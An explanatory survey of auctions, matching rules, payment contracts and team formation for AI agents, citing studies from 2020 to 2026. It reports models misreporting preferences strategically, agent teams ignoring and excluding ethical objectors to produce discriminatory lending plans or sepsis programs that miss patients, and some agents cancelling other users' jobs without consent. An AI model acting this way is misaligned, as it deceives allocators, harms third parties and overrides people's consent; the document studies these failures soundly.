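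The Boston mechanism, once used to assign pupils to schools in that city, rewards lying. Suppose Nina prefers job X to Y and Y to Z. Omar has priority over her for X, and she has priority over Petra for Y. Omar ranks X first and Petra ranks Y first. If Nina honestly ranks X first, she loses it to Omar, and because Petra has already secured Y, Nina gets Z. If she falsely ranks Y first, she gets Y. A different rule, deferred acceptance, makes all offers provisional. After losing X, Nina can still apply for Y and displace Petra, so she has nothing to gain by lying.

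The models often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism. Those that did usually got a place at least as high in their true rankings as they would have if everyone had reported truthfully. The same models mostly reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, which is evidence that the misreporting was strategic.

| Rule | Is honesty always the best policy? | Honest rankings by models | Honest rankings by people in earlier studies |
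|---|---|---|---|
| Workers choose one at a time in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 95% | About 55% |
| Deferred acceptance adjusted for efficiency | No | About 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

The comparison with people is best for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and some of the preferences from an experiment with human participants. People were more honest under the adjusted version, although it sometimes rewards lying. The models followed the theory more closely than people did.

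The exception was top trading cycles, in which each worker points to a favourite job and each job points to the worker with the highest priority for it. Workers in a closed loop get the jobs they point to, and the rest repeat the process. A worker can never gain by lying under this rule, but Gemini reported less truthfully than under the adjusted rule, where lying can help. It may have misunderstood the procedure or tried needlessly to game it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

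The models also gave fewer honest rankings when the story was about applying for jobs than when it was about applying for schools or nurseries, even though the rules and preferences were the same. The drop was clearest for GPT-5.2.

Some models named the rule or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. They had probably learned about it from published research. Imitating what they have read can therefore make models honest as well as dishonest. A company that invents its own rule for assigning tasks can't rely on models having read about it, even if it can prove that truthful reporting is the best strategy. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of such rules so that models can learn from them.

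A proof of this kind shows what a worker should do if it understands the rules and wants the best outcome. A given model may act differently, so a company has to test its model for honesty as well as for exchange rates. The company can still benefit from having a rule. When Hoshino and colleagues also let agents negotiate freely, with partners paired at random in each round, at most 60 per cent of the trials in any setting ended in a stable match, meaning one in which no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 per cent of trials.

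### The price of truthfulness

Even if every agent understands the rules, getting honest reports can make the assignment worse. The standard example is a scheduling problem that the computer scientists Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen posed more than two decades ago. Several machines have to complete a set of jobs as early as possible. If machine $i$ needs time $t_{ij}$ for job $j$, the allocator wants to minimise the time at which the last machine finishes:

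$$\max_i\ \sum_j t_{ij}\,x_{ij}.$$

In Nisan and Ronen's model, each machine belongs to an owner who knows how fast it can do each job and wants to be paid for its time. They applied the VCG mechanism, which here gives each job to the machine with the shortest reported time and pays that machine's owner the value of the second-shortest. Owners therefore do best by reporting their true times.

Suppose ten machines are available for ten equal jobs. One machine needs 59 minutes per job and the others need 60. The truthful auction gives all ten jobs to the fastest machine, which takes 590 minutes. If each machine took one job, the work would be finished in 60 minutes and use 599 minutes of total machine time. The auction therefore saves 9 minutes of machine time but delays the finish by almost nine hours. With $n$ machines and $n$ jobs, the work takes almost $n$ times as long as it needs to.

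An allocator could avoid this by limiting each machine to one job, as in the consulting firm example. But if the other nine machines each needed a week for a job, the limit would turn ten hours of work into a week. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that, for $n$ machines, no truthful rule without randomness can guarantee to finish in less than $n$ times the shortest possible time.

Nisan and Ronen could prove only that the factor was at least 2, and after two decades other researchers had raised this lower bound to just 3. In *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020) raised it to $1+\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 11 for 100 machines. The same researchers then proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023), so the factor for 100 machines is 100. This result holds even if the allocator has unlimited computing power.

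A smaller case shows how requiring a rule to be truthful can exclude the best plan. Two machines, A and B, have four jobs that each take an hour on either machine, and a truthful rule gives them two jobs each. B's owner then improves B so that it does its own two jobs almost instantly, though it now needs 61 minutes for either of A's. The best plan would move one of A's jobs to B and finish everything in about an hour, but a truthful rule can't move that job.

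The payment for a set of jobs can't depend on the owner's own report, or the owner would report whatever brought the most money. Before the improvement, B's owner must have had no reason to claim a false speed in order to get a third job, so the extra payment for that job was worth at most 60 minutes. The job now takes B 61 minutes. If the rule assigned it to B, B's owner would gain by reporting the old speeds, so the job stays with A and the work takes two hours.

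If machines differ only in overall speed, as in the example with ten machines, a better truthful rule can find the best schedule. The worst case arises when each machine has its own strengths, as language models do. Randomness helps a little, since one rule that is truthful on average guarantees a factor of $(n+5)/2$, or 7.5 for ten machines. An allocator that knows in advance how speeds are likely to vary can also do much better in typical cases.

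### Paying for results

All these auctions pay the worker whether or not the work succeeds. An allocator could instead pay only for success. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies a firm that does this. The firm doesn't know any agent's cost or chance of success, and it can't see whether the agent it chooses makes an effort.

If trying a task costs an agent $c$ and the agent succeeds with probability $p$, trying is worthwhile for the agent only if the payment for success is at least $c/p$.

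| Agent | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Lowest payment for success that makes trying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 4.00 |
| B | 3 | 90% | 3.33 |
| C | 0.30 | 10% | 3.00 |

In a simple auction between A and B, the agent that asks for the lower payment wins, and if it succeeds, it receives the amount the other asked for. If both ask for what they need, B wins, is paid 4 if it succeeds, and gains 0.60 on average. If A mistakenly believed that its chance of success was 80 per cent, it would ask for 2.50 and win. It would then receive 3.33 half the time and lose about 0.33 per attempt on average. Unlike a flat fee, paying for results therefore gives owners a reason to correct their agents' overconfidence.

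But the auction doesn't always find the best worker. If C joins, it wins because its attempts cost so little that it can afford to fail nine times out of ten. The firm's average profit then falls from 5.40 to 0.67. Asking agents for their chance of success wouldn't solve this, since C could claim B's figures and still gain from its occasional successes. The firm needs outside knowledge, such as a record of how often similar agents succeed. The best mechanism that Bollini and colleagues found uses such knowledge to decide which agents to favour, and agents do best under it by reporting truthfully.

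Agents' private information can still cost the firm most of its profit. If there are $N$ agents and each could be one of $K$ types, the firm can always earn at least $1/(NK)$ of the profit it would make if it knew every agent's type. With five agents and four types, that is only 5 per cent. In the worst case, no mechanism can do much better.

With several tasks, there may be no best mechanism. Bollini and colleagues describe a case with two agents and two tasks in which the firm can always increase its profit by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for them. The firm might offer an agent 100 times the pay with a hundredth of the chance, and then 10,000 times the pay with a ten-thousandth of the chance. No real firm could keep such promises, so it would have to limit the payments and accept a slightly lower profit.

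Paying for results also moves risk from the firm to the worker, and in a marketplace with both AI agents and people, the same contract is much harder on a person than on an agent's owner. Suppose A does 1,000 tasks, each with a one in two chance of earning 4. Its owner can expect 2,000, and the actual income will rarely differ from that by more than about 6 per cent. A person with the same chance of success who does four tasks has a 1 in 16 chance of earning nothing.

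### Deciding which answers to inspect

A client often can't see which model did the work, so an AI company might charge for its best model but use a cheaper one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) looks for a payment rule that would make using the better model more profitable for the company. Because checking every answer is expensive, the client starts with a crude signal and pays for a closer check only when that is likely to be worthwhile.

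They calculated the best rule for a company that could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, based on the models' answers to 805 questions. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The closer look was a comparison with an answer from another model, GPT-4 Turbo.

| Answer | Inspected? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Short, and better than GPT-4 Turbo's | Yes | $0.47 |
| Short, and not better | Yes | Nothing |
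| Long | No | $0.03 |

Under this rule, the company earns most by using GPT-4o. If a good answer is worth $2 to the client, the client gains $1.00 per question on average, 14 per cent more than under the best rule that doesn't adapt. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents this as evidence that paying for performance can get AI systems to use the best model. But the experiment was a calculation that assumed the company would choose whatever earned it most, and nobody offered money to a model or a company.

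It also assumed that the company could choose only the model, not the length of the answers. But a company could pad a short answer to collect the 3 cents, which would be profitable whenever the answer had less than about a 6 per cent chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo's. The client would then pay for a longer answer that was no better.

Saig and colleagues also considered software repairs, which a client can check with a few tests before deciding whether to run more. When tests are cheap, the best rule is to run more if the repair passes all of the first tests. As tests become more expensive, the best rule becomes to run more only if the repair fails all of the first tests, and eventually to run no more.

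### Whose interest a payment serves

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that it is useful to treat software agents as if they wanted to maximise payment minus cost, even though an agent can't spend its pay. They acknowledge that this partly conflates an agent with the company that provides it. They think an agent may take on the company's goals by design or through training.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as preliminary evidence. Its creator, Boris Cherny, said it did worse on complex tasks because Anthropic had let the model decide how long to think and had set its default effort level to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see this as an agent becoming more frugal in a way that raises the provider's profit. But people at Anthropic made both changes, so the example is better evidence of how a company responds to costs than of a model's preferences.

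Payment can affect an agent's work if the owner switches to a better model, allows more computing time, tells the agent to maximise income, or trains it on tasks where higher earnings count as success. If the owner does none of these, a larger payment doesn't change how the agent works.

The payment may also reach the wrong company. Suppose a client pays a translation firm for each accurate translation, and the firm uses an AI laboratory's language model and pays the laboratory for each word the model produces. The firm then has a reason to want short, accurate work, but the laboratory earns more if the model is wordy. Under a flat subscription, the laboratory would instead save money by providing less computing. The firm could pay the laboratory for results too, but only if the firm were large enough to negotiate its own terms.

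A contract can also benefit both parties and harm someone else. According to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, Amazon's 2026 guidance suggests paying an AI recruiter a fixed sum for each successful candidate it screens and another for each successful hire. Under such a contract, an agent that puts 500 applicants through an hour-long test to make one hire earns at least as much as one that needs only 20. The applicants, who are not party to the contract, do the extra work.

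## Teams of AI agents: sharing credit and staying together

Agents compete when they bid for tasks, but a large job often needs several agents, which must choose partners and divide the earnings. The theory of the core and the Shapley value assumes that participants know what each possible team would earn. Agents built on language models often misjudge these earnings, and some teams achieve less than their best member would have alone.

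### How agents choose teammates

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, model team formation as a hedonic game, in which agents care only about who their own teammates are. Each agent has a score from 0 to 1 in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A team is as good at each subject as its best member, but coordination costs rise faster than its size. If $c_{id}$ is agent $i$'s score in subject $d$, a team $S$ is worth

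$$v(S)=\frac13\sum_{d=1}^{3}\max_{i\in S}c_{id}\;-\;0.15\,|S|^{1.3},$$

and its members share this equally.

Guo and colleagues mainly study Nash stability, which means that no agent would rather join another team or work alone. Unlike the core, which concerns groups that leave by agreement, Nash stability lets a single agent move without its new teammates' consent. In one of the paper's examples, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25, while together they earn 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one gains by leaving, so no arrangement is Nash-stable. If the strong agent could refuse, both would work alone, and that arrangement would be stable.

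The paper also proves that agents settle into stable teams under certain conditions. Only one agent may move at a time, and every move that benefits an agent must also raise the combined value of all the teams. Since that total can't rise forever, the moves eventually stop. Agents must also judge teams with a margin of error below half the smallest difference between what they would receive from two teams. In the experiments, that limit was about 0.04, but the agents' margins of error were 0.14 to 0.22, so the proof doesn't cover them.

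A weaker result depends on how consistently agents answer when asked the same question again. For the six agents in the main experiment, it predicts a stable outcome at least 35 per cent of the time. The agents ran on 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and formed teams to answer 200 questions. Guo and colleagues ran 400 trials with each style of instruction.

| Instruction to the agents | Trials that ended in stable teams |
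|---|---|
| State which team you prefer | 41.8% |
| Reason step by step first | 58.4% |
| Compare skills, expected results and coordination costs first | 73.2% |

With the most detailed instructions, the share fell from 82 per cent for four agents to 57 per cent for ten.

However, the researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. The figures therefore show how often agents wanted to stay, not whether they could gain by moving. By the paper's formula, each of the six agents would earn more than 0.5 alone and at most 0.2 in any team. The only stable arrangement would be six agents working separately, but with the detailed instructions they formed 2.8 teams on average. An agent that makes the same mistake every time counts as stable by this test. In a market with real payments, a team of such agents could break up as soon as one member calculated its earnings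 correctly.

### Paying agents by contribution

Equal shares are easy to calculate but give a strong agent little reason to stay. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has agents negotiate shares based on their contributions. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers a payment accordingly. After the task, it estimates its contribution, calculates the share it is owed and negotiates with the others.

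The simplest test is an escape game. One agent loses 1 by pulling a lever that lets the other leave through a door and gain 10. Together they gain 9, and the Shapley value gives each 4.5, so the agent that leaves should transfer 5.5 to the other. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed without negotiation and succeeded only sometimes with ordinary negotiation. When they considered help and harm beforehand, they cooperated, but the first to reach an agreement could end up with too much. With the full procedure, the shares came close to 4.5 each.

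In a second game, four characters fight a monster. Attacking it earns a character 2 points, while healing or protecting the others earns only 0.5, although the team needs both to win. Under ordinary negotiation, the agents favoured attacking and neglected protection. With Shapley-Coop, payments corrected the unfair burden created by the game's rewards, and the agents shared the protective work and performed better.

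The third test used a simulated software company with six roles. Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a measure of its output. The measure combined code, decisions, documents and bug fixes, using weights from industry benchmarks. These are the results for a program that calculates body mass index.

| Role | Share of measured output | Share of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 30.9–47.1% | 25% |
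| Reviewer | 11.1–17.9% | 12% |
| Chief executive | 7.5–17.5% | 15% |
| Chief product officer | 5.4–14.4% | 20% |
| Chief technology officer | 5.0–11.7% | 25% |
| Counsellor | 2.1–6.4% | 3% |

The technology officer made two decisions and received as much as the programmer, who wrote most of the code. In a second project, a painting program, the rewards followed output more closely. Hua and colleagues attribute the differences for leaders to subjective judgements about management. But output is also a doubtful standard, because one good decision can matter more than a hundred lines of code. Measuring the technology officer's contribution in Shapley's sense would require running the project without one. The paper also at one point describes the rewards as human-assigned, so this test may be weak evidence of how agents would divide them.

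### Measuring contributions

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the result of every possible team. Each of $n$ agents is either in a team or out of it, so there are $2^n$ possible teams, including the empty one. Six agents can form 64 teams, ten can form 1,024, and twenty can form more than a million. Because a language model's results vary from run to run, an allocator would have to test each team several times.

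The allocator can estimate each agent's contribution by sampling. It puts the agents in a random order, adds them to the team one at a time and records how much each addition changes the result. It repeats this with other random orders and averages the changes for each agent. With twenty agents, 200 orders take 4,000 team runs, compared with about a million to test every possible team. If the changes from adding an agent have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 1 point after 100 orders and half a point after 400. The method can still miss an agent that matters only in a rare combination.

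Even sampling requires repeating a job with parts of the team missing, which a client may not want to pay for. Shapley-Coop avoids this by having agents estimate their contributions from the record of the finished job. But its formula for this step uses the same number in every term, the amount the team would have lost without the agent. The weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1, so the result is that number. In the escape game, the team would lose all 9 if either agent were missing, so each could claim 9. In the example of the firm, Ana and the machine, the team would lose nothing if only Ana or only the machine were missing, so each would claim 0 instead of the Shapley value of 2.

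Even with a correct formula, agents would still have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three agents contribute equally and share 12 units of credit, and the allocator scales their claims to fit that total. If two honestly claim 4 and one claims 8, the exaggerator gets 6 and the others get 3 each. Negotiation lets the others object, but it also rewards whoever argues best. The allocator can measure contributions itself, though an agent could still raise its share by making itself hard to replace, for example by leaving its code unexplained.

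### When a partner lowers the score

All these methods divide the earnings of a team that already exists. *The Collaboration Tax* raises doubts about whether the team should exist. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested 11 models on 32 puzzles, such as finding a route through a maze or working out a seating plan. One copy of a model received the whole puzzle. In the other condition, two copies each received part of it and had to exchange messages. The tax is the difference in their scores:

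$$\text{tax}=\text{score of one agent with all the information}-\text{score of the pair}.$$

The weakest models lost about half their score when they worked in pairs. Stronger models lost less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs on puzzles like the seating plan. The researchers then paired three strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1 nano, and let each model take either role.

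| Strong model | Its own score | GPT-4.1 nano's own score | Mixed pair's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9 | 35.2 | 73.1 and 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 93.2 | 35.2 | 70.6 and 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.2 | 35.2 | 71.8 and 72.8 |

All six arrangements that paired the stronger model with GPT-4.1 nano scored lower than the stronger model did without it. This is true whether the stronger model's own score came from two copies working together or from one copy with the whole puzzle. Sun and colleagues describe the models' own scores both ways.

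Many failures came from poor communication between agents. In one maze, an agent swapped rows and columns and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned their route around them. The researchers told agents to state only facts they could trace, ask for missing information, write down their combined information and recalculate the answer before accepting it. These instructions recovered about 38 per cent of the tax, but only 10 per cent without the one to recalculate.

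The tax measures how much worse agents do when they split information that one agent could have held. It is less relevant to two hospitals that can't show each other their patients' records, because neither could do the whole job alone. But many companies split a project among agents even though one agent could read all of it.

In those cases, the usual tools for dividing gains can mislead. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 nano score 73.1 together, but Sonnet scores 86.9 alone. No division of 73.1 can give Sonnet that much, so the core is empty. The Shapley value still assigns GPT-4.1 nano a share. It adds 35.2 if it joins first and lowers the score by 13.8 if it joins second, so its average contribution is 10.7. An agent can therefore have a positive Shapley value even when the team would do better without it. Zhang and colleagues assumed convexity for their network-security agents, but that assumption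 also fails here because GPT-4.1 nano adds less to a larger team.

The allocator should choose the team before it divides the reward. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) proposes adding the most useful remaining agent, one at a time, until the next would cost more than it contributes. In a simulation with eight available agents, this rule picked about two and achieved 99.5 per cent of the best possible value, while using all eight achieved 38.8 per cent. The simulated agents had overlapping skills, which favours small teams. The rule achieved as little as 66 per cent of the best possible value when the simulation no longer had diminishing returns or when the estimates were unreliable. It can miss a pair of specialists who are useful only together, because neither seems worth adding first.

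### A stable team that does harm

Even a well-chosen team may profit at the expense of people outside it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Ten were requests for business advice based on misconduct that US regulators had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks in which safety conflicted with profit.

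With Claude Opus 4.1, the consulting teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. In the programming tasks, teams scored about 0.15 lower than single agents on ethics. Single agents refused unethical requests more often, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks. Another language model had graded the proposals, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of them. On ethics, these raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

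Some agents in the consulting teams objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In coalition theory terms, the others had formed a team without the objectors. An example shows why that team could be stable. Two agents can write a lending plan worth 12 to them. A third agent would remove a discriminatory clause, lowering the plan's value to 9. The first two can't each get 6 if they include the third, so they leave it out. Splitting the 12 equally then gives each of them its Shapley value, and the split is in the core. The clause harms the borrowers, who aren't players in the game.

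A penalty for discriminatory plans can change this. If the two agents expect to lose 5 for such a plan, they earn 7 without the third agent and 9 with it. The third agent then adds 2, so a division of 3.5, 3.5 and 2 is stable. The third agent adds value only if the expected penalty is more than 3. If regulators catch one discriminatory plan in ten, the fine has to be more than 30.

Better training of individual agents sometimes helped. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in consulting and in one of the two programming tasks, but stayed as large as before in the other. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

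### A task that nobody was given

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap, using the same two programming tasks with five Claude models. Either one agent worked alone or a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The first task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95 per cent of cases and spends at most $1,000 per patient on average. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, that budget pays for only 14 treatments, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

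Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. The share of cases caught was lower for teams by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, by about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and by 5 or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 points with the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of the team on another task.

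Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap, but only 16 per cent of the gap for news recommendations. The researchers observed the behaviours without assigning them at random, so these figures don't prove that the behaviours caused the gaps.

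Each programmer was assigned a single module, so they were partly following instructions. An allocator's formula ensures that someone does each task on its list, but the manager hadn't listed "check that the whole program is safe" as a task. The table shows how changes to the team affected safety, averaged over the five models.

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
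|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Name one programmer as safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Have the manager write a safety document | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Add both the lead and the document | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| Replace the team with one agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

The safety lead could change any part of the program. Telling every programmer they were responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them check more. More caution isn't always better, because a program that treated everyone would catch every case at $4,000 per patient. The researchers therefore used the single agent's choice as their standard. Combining the safety lead with the document most reliably brought teams back to that choice.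 The tests covered only Claude models.

### One agent per person

Those teams served one client, but agents for different people increasingly share a budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 such situations. Either each person had a separate agent that could message the other agents, or one coordinator served everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

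| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

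In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator met one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

In the trials with the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in large groups. When the number of users rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, according to a model that judged the transcripts, while Opus 5 never did so. Trials with such interference usually produced more total value. A company that ranked the models by total value alone would in effect give no weight to consent.

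Naming a leader helped here too. When a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator. But among the personal assistants, letting only a lead place the order worked no better than trying again. Nearly every special request reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late, after it had started to check out. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed trials succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46 per cent without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the separate agents' success to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't receive those instructions.

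A coordinator may also be hard to impose on people who can choose their own agents. The coordinator more than doubled the value that researchers got from the computing budget, partly by putting the most important jobs first. But a researcher whose jobs always come last might still prefer an agent that competes for her share. The others could persuade her to join by promising her part of the next night's budget, since coordination would give them plenty of extra value to share.
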